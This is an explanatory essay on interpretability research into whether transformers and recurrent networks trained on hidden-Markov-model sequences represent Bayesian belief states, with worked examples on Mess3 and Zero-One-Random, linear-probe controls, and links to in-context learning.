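# Do sequence models learn the structure of the processes that generate their data, and does this explain in-context learning?

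## Token sequences, hidden processes and learning from context

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next token in a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The training data contains only sequences of tokens, not the process that produced them, such as an author at work or a game with rules. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, ask whether training on these sequences alone leads a network to represent that process. If it does, this might explain in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences, because experimenters know exactly what process generated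 them.

### Next-token training

At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If the model assigned probability p to the token that follows, the penalty is −log p. With base-2 logarithms the penalty is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. The average penalty over the data is the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it through many small changes to the weights.

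In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the expected loss on a sequence as a sum with one term for each position. The term for position n is the average of −log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where the bar means "given". Its minimum is the entropy of the token at position n given the tokens before it, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor with the true probabilities. A model reaches this minimum only if its probabilities match the true ones.

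### Processes and hidden Markov models

A stochastic process, or process for short, is a probability distribution over token sequences. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), remark that this sounds much like a description of a training set. Studying a process requires a generator for it, usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

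For example, the Zero-One-Random process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, so part of a sequence might be 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. Its HMM has three states, S0, S1 and SR, one for each phase of the cycle. A sequence is equally likely to begin in any phase.

Two matrices, one for each token, describe everything the generator does. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the generator, now in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this definition, which gives:

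| T(0): emits 0 | to S0 | to S1 | to SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| from S0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| from S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from SR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

| T(1): emits 1 | to S0 | to S1 | to SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| from S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from S1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from SR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

To find the probability of any sequence, we multiply the row vector of initial probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), by the matrix of each token in turn and add up the entries of the result. For the sequence 1 1, the first multiplication by T(1) gives (1/6, 0, 1/3) and the second gives (1/6, 0, 0), so the probability is 1/6. A third multiplication by T(1) gives all zeros, because the process never produces three 1s in a row.

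An observer of this process sees the bits but not the states. A single 1 might be the fixed 1 of the cycle or the random bit. If another 1 follows immediately, the first must have been the fixed 1, because a 0 always follows the random bit. A good predictor has to reweigh these possibilities as each token arrives, which is called belief updating.

### Transformers and linear probes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. The network then applies a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step as

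new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions to the vector at the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, another map turns each position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

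If a network represents the hidden state of a process, these vectors, which researchers call activations, should contain that information. The standard test is a linear probe. An experimenter runs many sequences through the network, records an activation vector a for each, computes the quantity b that the network is supposed to represent, and fits a matrix W and a constant vector c so that Wa + c is as close to b as possible. In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, b is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The probe succeeds if it also predicts b on sequences not used in the fit.

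A high probe score needs a baseline for comparison, because activations have many dimensions and even an untrained network's activations carry traces of the input. When Ray and colleagues fitted a probe to a transformer trained on a process with six hidden states, it accounted for about 98.5% of the variance in the target, but a probe fitted the same way to an untrained network already accounted for about 45%. Only the gap between the two figures is evidence of learning. Barez and colleagues recommend both this baseline and a control task, in which the experimenter assigns random labels to the inputs and checks how well a probe can fit those labels.

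A successful linear probe shows that a network's activations contain information that a linear map can read, but not that the network uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases, compared with about 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, swapping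 some middle-layer activations between images changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to erase the direction the probe found, or replace it with the corresponding part of another input's activations, and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A failed linear probe also does not prove that a network lacks the information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts one of their test processes perfectly without any linear representation of the hidden-state probabilities.

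### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different measurements, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues noted in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Some mean that prediction error falls as the input gets longer. Others mean that a model can perform a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, the sense Brown and colleagues popularized with GPT-3 in 2020.

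Falling error can be seen by plotting the in-context loss, which is the average prediction error at each position in the input. A perfect predictor of the Zero-One-Random process has an in-context loss of 1 bit at the first token, about 0.92 at the second, 0.67 at the third and 0.33 from the fourth onwards. The first three tokens always reveal the phase of the cycle, and after that only every third token is uncertain. For real text, Olsson and colleagues used a rough summary, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many documents. The more negative the number, the more the model gains from context. Later papers often reverse the sign and call it the token-loss difference.

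Few-shot tasks, which include a handful of examples in the prompt, can be further divided into extractive and abstractive tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. In an extractive task, the model can copy the answer from the prompt: after "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" the right continuation is "pen", the first item in the list. In an abstractive task, the answer does not appear in the prompt: after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" it is "Cairo". An earlier paper, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), defined abstractive tasks as those whose answers come from what the model retained from training. In the Egypt example, the prompt shows the relation between country and capital, but the fact that Cairo is Egypt's capital comes from the model's weights.

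Falling loss and few-shot success depend partly on different attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples have in common. Removing these heads had little effect on the token-loss difference, which depended more on induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The contrast on the token-loss difference appeared only in models above about 345 million parameters and shrank as models grew. The separation is therefore not absolute, but it is large enough that an explanation of falling loss does not automatically explain few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt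 recommend separate names for the two.

### The argument in four premises

The case that in-context learning comes from learning the structure of the data joins claims from several lines of work. It has four premises:

1. Training data come from processes with hidden structure.
2. Predicting those data well requires inferring that structure from the context.
3. Trained networks do infer the structure and represent it.
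4. That inference is what in-context learning consists of, few-shot tasks included.

Premise 1 is hard to refute in its weakest form, because every process has an HMM that generates it, if the HMM may have infinitely many states. For example, no finite HMM can generate correctly matched parentheses nested to any depth, but an HMM with an infinite chain of states can. The premise has content only if the structure is compact enough for a network to learn. Data without any dependence between tokens would count against the premise. Riechers and colleagues give the example of tosses of one biased coin, where the past carries no information about the next toss and a transformer trained on such sequences shows no in-context learning. The hidden structure is also not unique, because infinitely many HMMs generate the same process and a network trained only on sequences cannot distinguish them. Shai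 and colleagues reply that every process has a canonical minimal representation, fixed by what different pasts imply about the future, and that one should expect a network to learn this representation.

Premise 2 says that good prediction requires inference. The obvious alternative is a lookup table. If a table of the last few tokens predicts as well as anything can, there is no need to infer a hidden state. In the Golden Mean process, a sequence of bits that never has two 1s in a row, the last token is enough. For Zero-One-Random, a table with six entries, one for each possible run of three tokens, predicts as well as possible once three tokens have appeared. Such tables fail for the Even process, in which the number of 1s between any two 0s must be even. A run of 1s can have any length, so no fixed window is always long enough, although the generator has only two states. For natural language,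 premise 2 would be in doubt if statistics over short windows matched the best available predictor.

Premise 3 would fail if probes did no better on trained networks than on untrained ones, or if networks reached low loss while representing only next-token probabilities and no further distinctions between hidden states. The premise covers inference as well as representation, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Shai and colleagues say they established that the network represents hidden-state probabilities but did not directly test whether it computes them by Bayesian updating.

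Premise 4 matters most to the argument and follows least directly from the other premises. The argument connects to few-shot tasks through data from many sources, where each document comes from one source that a reader has to identify. Ray and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues with proposing that a model likewise infers which hidden concept produced a prompt. A list of countries and capitals would then be evidence about the kind of document it belongs to. But such prompts may be unlike anything in the training data, and the mathematical results of Riechers and colleagues cover only inputs with the same statistics as the training data. Premise 4 would lose support if models solved few-shot tasks by some unrelated mechanism, or if they represented the relevant structure but could not use it.

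So premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false, and something close to this happens in practice. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a grid or a line and gave four open models long sequences of moves between neighbouring words. The models' activations came to mirror the layout, with neighbouring words close together. The models reliably predicted a valid neighbour when the sequence continued directly in their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction, although the layout was just as clear in their activations. They also struggled in a few-shot test whose examples mapped each word to the word two steps below it, with accuracy reaching only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% once the prompt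 stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation that a model has learned but struggles to use "inert".

The layouts in this experiment were new to the models, which leaves open whether structure learned over a whole training run is easier to use. A second result suggests that the answer may depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how straight a path the activations of Gemma-2-27B trace from token to token. With more context, the path became straighter on ordinary text and on grid walks, and on the walks straighter paths accompanied better prediction. On few-shot tasks, the path straightened inconsistently, and straightening did not correlate with whether the model answered correctly. Straightness is only one property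 of activations, and a model could infer a task without it. Still, the finding fits the researchers' view that in-context learning is "not a monolithic process". If so, premise 4 could hold for continuous prediction and fail for some few-shot tasks.

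## What an optimal predictor must remember: belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, gives an exact form of Premise 2, that predicting well requires inferring hidden structure. Paul Riechers told Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that the field grew out of chaos theory. Physicists had found that even with deterministic equations they could forecast only a limited time ahead, and they wanted to know how well anyone could predict such systems. That depends on what an observer remembers about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the central results in *Computational Mechanics* (1999).

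### Pasts that imply the same future

An observer could remember the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. With two tokens, there are more than a million histories of length 20. Most of the differences between them do not matter for prediction. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both. In the Golden Mean process, which never has two 1s in a row, all histories that end in 0 are equivalent, and so are all histories that end in 1. An observer needs to know only which of these two classes the history belongs to.

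Shalizi and Crutchfield call the classes causal states. They proved that knowing the class allows predictions as good as knowing the whole history, and that no smaller memory does as well. If a grouping of histories puts some from two causal states in the same group, a prediction from that group has to average two different distributions over futures, which adds uncertainty. Any grouping that predicts equally well must therefore keep the causal states apart, although it may divide them further. The smallest such grouping is unique, except in how it assigns histories that have probability zero.

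The size of the memory is the entropy of the current class. In the Golden Mean process where 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 0, one token in three is a 1, so the memory is about 0.92 bits. Yet the past and the future share only about 0.25 bits of information. The observer has to store the last token in full, although it reduces uncertainty about the future only a little. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the shared information never exceeds the memory.

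### Updating a belief

Checking every possible future is impractical, but an observer who knows an HMM for the process has a shortcut. The observer keeps a belief state η, a row vector with one probability for each hidden state, and changes it when token x arrives:

new belief = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Here T(x) is the matrix for token x, and **1** is a column vector of ones, so multiplying a row vector by **1** sums its entries.

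This is Bayes' rule. Entry j of ηT(x) is the joint probability, given the past, that the token is x and the new state is j. It is the sum, over every state i, of the probability of being in i times the probability of emitting x and moving to j from there. The denominator is the probability that the observer assigned to x before seeing it, so the same calculation also produces the next-token prediction. Dividing by it gives the probability of state j given the past and the new token. The hidden state can change with each token, unlike the hidden quantity in many textbook uses of Bayes' rule, and multiplying by T(x) accounts for both the evidence from x and the change of state.

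For the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, we write beliefs in the order S0, S1, SR. The starting belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is a 1:

- S0 never emits a 1, so its share disappears.
- S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, so its 1/3 goes to SR.
- SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, so 1/6 goes to S0.

This gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives (1/3, 0, 2/3), so the generator is probably about to emit its random bit but may be about to emit its fixed 0. If a second 1 arrives, S0 contributes nothing, and SR passes half of its 2/3 to S0. The result is (1/3, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) after division. The observer now knows the state and will know it after every later token, because in this generator the current state and the emitted token together determine the next state.

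As Ray and colleagues point out, every sequence from this process leads to one of only seven beliefs:

| Shortest history | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Probability that the next token is 1 | Probability that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
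| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table also explains the in-context loss of this process. The loss at the third token is 0.67 bits because two times in three the history is 01 or 10, and the next token is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the remaining cases, 00 and 11, the next token is certain and adds no loss.

### Why next-token odds are not enough

Three of the seven beliefs give even odds for the next token: the starting belief and the beliefs after 01 and after 10. But the probability that the token after that is a 1 is 1/2, 0 and 3/4 respectively. An observer who remembered only the next-token odds could not tell these cases apart.

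The loss of information soon causes errors. Suppose the next token is 0 in both of the last two cases. After 010 the generator is in S0 and must emit 0 next, while after 100 it is in S1 and must emit 1. An observer who remembered only "even odds" and then saw a 0 could not distinguish the two cases, and would have to make the same prediction in both.

The same reasoning applies to any recurrent neural network, which updates a single vector with each token and has no other memory of earlier tokens. Suppose two histories leave the network with the same vector, but some continuation is more likely after one than after the other. The correct next-token probabilities must then differ at some point in that continuation. But the network outputs the same probabilities in both cases, because it started from the same vector and has read the same tokens since, so it is wrong in at least one. To reach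 the lowest possible loss, it must assign different vectors to histories that give different probabilities for what follows. Training on the next token alone can therefore force a network to retain information about tokens much further ahead.

Because training sequences are finite, the requirement to remember everything that helps predict the future weakens towards the end of the training window. At the last position only the next token affects the loss, and shortly before it only the next few do. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that an observer who has to predict only a fixed number of tokens ahead can merge causal states whose predictions differ only beyond that point.

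### Mess3 and its fractal

An observer of the Mess3 process never becomes certain of its hidden state. The process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, with one token matching each state. At each step, the generator stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to each of the other two with probability x. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, or each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, for example, the state changes rarely and most tokens match it.

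With these values, one A changes the observer's belief from equal probabilities to 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. A second A raises the probability of state A to about 0.97. A followed by B gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B followed by A gives about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The more recent token affects the belief more because the state may have changed since the earlier one. Since any state can emit any token, the observer never becomes certain of the state, and new histories keep producing new beliefs.

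We can plot these beliefs as points in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The update for A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it, stretched towards corner A. The updates for B and C do the same for their own corners. After a long history, the last token determines which of these three smaller triangles contains the current belief. The token before it determines which of three still smaller triangles within that one contains the belief, and so on. Because the observer applies the same three updates at every step, the resulting set is a fractal. It contains three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three more.

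Zero-One-Random also has a fixed set of updates, but they soon move every belief to a corner. In Mess3, by contrast, the current state and the next token do not determine the next state, so even an observer who learned the exact state would become uncertain again one step later.

Mess3 also differs from Zero-One-Random in that no two beliefs give the same next-token odds, so the odds alone determine the belief. Finding Mess3's intricate fractal in a network therefore would not show that the network retains more than next-token odds. Testing for that requires a process like Zero-One-Random, where some different beliefs give the same next-token odds.

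### Predicting can take more memory than generating

The generator of Mess3 has three states, but an exact predictor needs infinitely many beliefs. The generator is always in one definite state, but the predictor can't see which, so it has to distinguish every degree of uncertainty that the tokens can produce. Even for Zero-One-Random, whose generator also has three states, the predictor needs seven beliefs, although it uses only three of them once it has found the phase.

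In the interview with Filan, Riechers compares this to a fox hunting a mouse. The mouse may follow a simple rule with some randomness, but the fox has to work out what this particular mouse will do next, and being able to behave like a mouse is not enough for that. Adam Shai, who came from neuroscience, says in the same interview that his former colleagues tended to treat inference as a side issue once they had a generative model. In Mess3, however, most of the complexity is in the inference.

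For a neural network, however, the number of distinct beliefs may matter less than the number of dimensions they occupy. All of the Mess3 beliefs lie in a flat triangle, so two numbers are enough to specify each one. A network's activations are continuous, so it can represent infinitely many beliefs along two directions of its activation space, limited only by numerical precision. The probability of any given continuation changes in proportion to the change in the belief, so a network that blurs the finest details of the fractal loses little accuracy.

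### Which generator the beliefs are about

Infinitely many HMMs generate any given process, so a belief over "the" hidden states is ambiguous. For example, an HMM with a single state can generate the tosses of a fair coin. So can an HMM with two states that both emit 0 and 1 with equal probability, where a 0 leads to the first state and a 1 leads to the second. An observer who tracks the state of the second HMM changes belief whenever a toss differs from the one before, but the predictions stay the same, so training a network to predict the tosses gives no pressure to represent these changes.

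We can remove such redundancy by comparing the probabilities of continuations. Given belief η, a continuation w has probability ηT(w)**1**, where T(w) is the product of the matrices for the tokens in w. Two beliefs are predictively equivalent if they give the same probability for every w. Merging equivalent beliefs leaves only differences that affect the probability of some continuation. For the two-state coin, all beliefs merge into a single point.

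Without redundancy, the arrangement of beliefs is the same for every generator of a process, up to a linear map. Shai and colleagues use a result from David Upper's 1997 thesis on hidden Markov models, which shows that every process has a canonical representation in the space of probability distributions over all futures. The formula above is linear in η, so the beliefs are arranged as the distributions are in this space. If one history implies a distribution over futures halfway between those of two other histories, its belief vector lies halfway between theirs. Two generators may stretch or rotate this arrangement differently, but a linear probe can fit any linear map, so an experimenter may use either version as the target.

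### Generalized hidden Markov models

The smallest description of this arrangement is not always an HMM. The formula ηT(w)**1** works as long as it gives every sequence a non-negative probability and the probabilities add up to one, so the individual entries of η and T(x) need not be probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses generalized HMMs, which keep the formula but allow negative entries. They can also replace the column of ones with another fixed vector, provided the sum of all the matrices T(x) leaves that vector unchanged. The update rule has the same form, and the predictive vector it produces still determines the probability of every future, but this vector need not be a probability distribution over hidden states.

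With this extra freedom, a finite model can generate some processes for which an HMM would need infinitely many states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai describe one with four tokens, called the Bloch Walk, that a single quantum bit can generate but no finite HMM can. Its predictive vectors lie in a disc. A finite HMM has finitely many states of certainty, which are the corners of its set of possible beliefs, whereas every point on the disc's edge is a state of certainty. Another example is the Moon process, which a generalized HMM with three dimensions can generate but no finite HMM or finite quantum system can. The sequences are ordinary random sequences, and a computer can track the predictive vectors with ordinary arithmetic.

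Shai and colleagues originally expected transformers to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal HMM. An HMM would need infinitely many states to generate the Bloch Walk, although two numbers specify any predictive vector. The later hypothesis is therefore that networks represent the predictive vectors of the smallest generalized HMM. Both hypotheses make the same prediction for Mess3.

### From the theorem to a transformer

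The argument about recurrent networks does not apply directly to transformers. A recurrent network has to store everything it will need in one vector, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at earlier positions. If a transformer drops a distinction at one position, it may still be able to recompute that distinction later from the tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that the layers at each position, taken together, hold everything that the past implies about the future. This is plausible but goes beyond what the theorem establishes.

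The theorem also doesn't determine which layer should hold the belief. The last layer only has to produce next-token odds, so the network can discard any other distinctions before that layer. Shai and colleagues therefore expect the belief geometry to survive to the last layer for Mess3, where the odds determine the belief, but not necessarily for processes in which different beliefs give the same odds. Earlier layers may also contain something other than the optimal belief, because the update rule processes tokens one at a time while a transformer layer processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found intermediate fractals in simple settings that resemble the optimal geometry but differ from it.

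A transformer can predict well without satisfying the strongest version of the prediction, that a linear map can recover the beliefs from its activations. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. This process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Its generator has five states, and an observer can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which share the same next-token odds.

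A network can hold all the information in a belief state without representing it linearly. Suppose three possibilities, A, B and C, are equally likely at first, and the network stores a yes-or-no flag for each, recording whether the evidence has ruled it out. The flags determine the belief exactly. But ruling out B raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2 if C is still possible, and from 1/2 to 1 if C has already been ruled out. A linear map would have to add the same amount for B's flag in both cases, so it cannot turn the flags into the belief. An MLP layer could still calculate the correct predictions from them.

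A model could also store logarithms of probabilities. This would suit a transformer's final step, which computes a linear function of the activations for each possible next token and then exponentiates the results to get probabilities. Ray and colleagues note that their predicted geometry assumes that the representation updates linearly, apart from the division that makes probabilities add up to one, and that token probabilities are a linear function of the representation. Other encodings are possible without these assumptions.

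The counterexample also weakens Shai and colleagues' suggestion that a model with minimal loss needs at least as many residual-stream dimensions as the minimal generator has states. This would follow if the model had to represent every belief linearly, but a nonlinear code could use fewer dimensions. They also accept that for board games or natural language, the full space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so any model must compress it. The theorem about optimal prediction does not determine which distinctions the model should drop.

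A linear belief geometry is therefore a prediction about what training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues argue that because a transformer can solve the task without this geometry, finding it in trained networks is a substantive empirical result.

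## Whether trained networks represent belief states

In 2024 Shai and colleagues tested whether training produces a linear representation of belief states, using two processes for which they could calculate those states exactly. Most later work builds on their experiment.

### The fractal in the residual stream

The first process was Mess3, for which the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. They ran every possible input through the trained network and fit a linear probe by regression from the residual stream after the last layer to the exact belief states. The plotted output of the probe closely resembled the predicted fractal.

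The regression's target was the fractal, so Shai and colleagues had to rule out that the fitting alone had produced the fractal they found. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar to that of the full fit. Finally, they repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression's error fell along with the network's prediction loss.

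These controls are good evidence that training produced the geometry. But Mess3 cannot show whether a network retains more than next-token probabilities. The second process, Random-Random-XOR, tests this because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities.

Here Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could after joining the vectors from all layers into one vector. They then measured the distance between each pair of beliefs as the network represented them. The distances between the true beliefs accounted for these distances well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the distances between next-token probabilities did not (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that do not affect the next token, although no single layer held them all.

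The regression behind this second result could fit some of the pattern by chance, because the joined vector has at least 256 entries and the process can produce at most 512 different sequences of length ten. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffled and held-out tests only for Mess3. However, they found that the error of the fit for Random-Random-XOR fell as the prediction loss fell, which a chance fit would not explain.

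### How attention approximates a step-by-step update

An attention layer cannot update beliefs one token at a time, as Bayes' rule does. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single layer copes with this. In the first layer, the vector that attention fetches from an earlier position can depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Attention can therefore only add up what each token, taken alone, implies about the present state:

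approximate belief = π + sum over all tokens so far of [P(present state | that token) − π]

Here π is the belief before any token, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for Mess3. Each bracket is a correction, and corrections from older tokens are smaller because the state may have changed since. Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability x, so every step multiplies the difference between two states' probabilities by 1 − 3x.

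With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, for example, this factor is 0.55. One A gives the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of about +0.27 for state A and −0.13 for each of the others. One step later, the same A contributes only 0.55 times as much. Adding the corrections gives values close to the exact beliefs at first:

| History | Exact belief in A, B, C | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
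| AA | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| AB | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| AAA | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 |
| a long run of As | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The sum overshoots in a long run of As because it counts each one in full, even when the earlier ones have already made state A likely. Bayes' rule gives less weight to expected evidence.

The formula also predicts a different fractal. Each new token shrinks the previous point's offset from the centre by 0.55 and adds a fixed step towards one corner. The result contains three undistorted copies of itself, whereas the exact update stretches and squeezes its copies. Piotrowski and colleagues looked for this pattern inside trained networks and found the following steps:

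1. Each position turns its token into a vector. These vectors point in three directions, one for each corner of the triangle.
2. Attention weights depend almost entirely on distance and shrink by a factor of about 1 − 3x with each step back.
3. The weighted sum places the residual stream on the predicted intermediate fractal.
4. The MLP bends this fractal into the exact belief geometry, working on each position separately.

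The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3, where 1 − 3x is negative. The state then changes so often that an A makes state A less likely one step later, more likely two steps later, and so on. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the contributions of a single head cannot alternate in sign. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads succeeded, with the heads' vectors pointing in opposite directions and their combined contributions alternating in sign.

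These findings are stronger evidence about how the network computes than a probe alone, because the theory predicted attention weights and the need for a second head as well as the final geometry. But the formula matched the intermediate fractal less well when α was outside the range 0.2 to 0.6, where it had matched well. With the values Shai and colleagues used, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, it would give state A an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As in a row. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for how the MLP corrects the approximation, and they studied only one family of processes.

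### Processes that no finite HMM can generate

Riechers, Elliott and Shai tested whether networks learn beliefs over the states of an HMM or the more general predictive vectors. They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network to predict the next token in sequences from the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, then fitted linear maps from the activations to the predictive vectors.

The maps recovered the disc of the Bloch Walk and the curved shapes of the Moon process. Riechers, Elliott and Shai then compared the angles between pairs of vectors in the recovered and true geometries. For transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three processes. Randomly initialized networks fitted poorly. On the Bloch Walk, the fitting error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 training epochs.

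As a rival target, the researchers used the beliefs of an ordinary model that remembers only the last three tokens. The fit was much worse, with R² between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. This is evidence against a lookup table of recent tokens, but it doesn't rule out every ordinary HMM, since one with many overlapping states might approximate the disc closely. Still, two numbers are enough to specify a point on the disc, and the networks' activations matched this two-dimensional layout. The researchers call these representations "quantum" and "post-quantum" after the theories that describe the generators.

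### When an untrained network does as well

Poor results from untrained networks are an important part of this evidence, but untrained networks don't do poorly on every process. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four states and six tokens, keeping the transitions fixed and varying how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Every network came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Linear probes recovered beliefs with R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 in the easy, medium and hard versions.

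Probes on an untrained network did about as well as probes on a trained one in all three versions. A probe that used only the identities of the last four tokens did about as well in one version and was clearly more accurate in the medium and hard versions. These scores are therefore no evidence that training created a belief representation.

The results likely differ from those on Mess3 because tokens stay informative for less time in Abdullah X's process. After four steps, what a token reveals about the present state shrinks to at most about a sixth of its original strength, compared with about half in Mess3 with x = 0.05. If recent tokens almost determine the belief, a probe can estimate it even from a network with random weights, because the activations retain enough traces of those tokens. A convincing test needs a process in which beliefs depend on a longer history or on combinations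 of tokens.

### What happens with longer training

Shai and colleagues found that the geometry sharpened during training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) measured this over much longer runs. "Scale" here means the number of training steps, and with it the amount of data. The network always had about 142,000 parameters, so the study does not show how belief representations change with model size.

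Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The excess prediction loss and the error of the belief probe both fell roughly as power laws, so each tenfold increase in training cut each by a roughly constant factor. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe error fell for about 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off.

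The error should have kept falling if the network were converging on exact Bayesian beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network instead passes close to those beliefs on its way to a slightly different representation that a transformer of this size can express. A simple model of this idea predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but did not match the measured curve in detail. The reversal also comes from a single run. The study links better representation with better prediction but does not establish which causes the other.

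### Whether the network uses the beliefs

The original experiment did not test whether changing the represented belief changes the prediction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this with Shai and colleagues' trained Mess3 network. They fitted a probe by ordinary regression, as in the original study. To steer the network, they made the smallest change to its activations that would move the probe's reading from one belief to another. If the network uses what the probe reads, its next-token probabilities should change to those the new belief implies.

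Steering with the ordinary probe had almost no effect, although the probe read the beliefs almost perfectly. The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. For each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of inputs and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary can then receive an enormous weight, even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 91% of the probe's squared weight. A minute change along such a direction moves the probe's reading but not the network's output.

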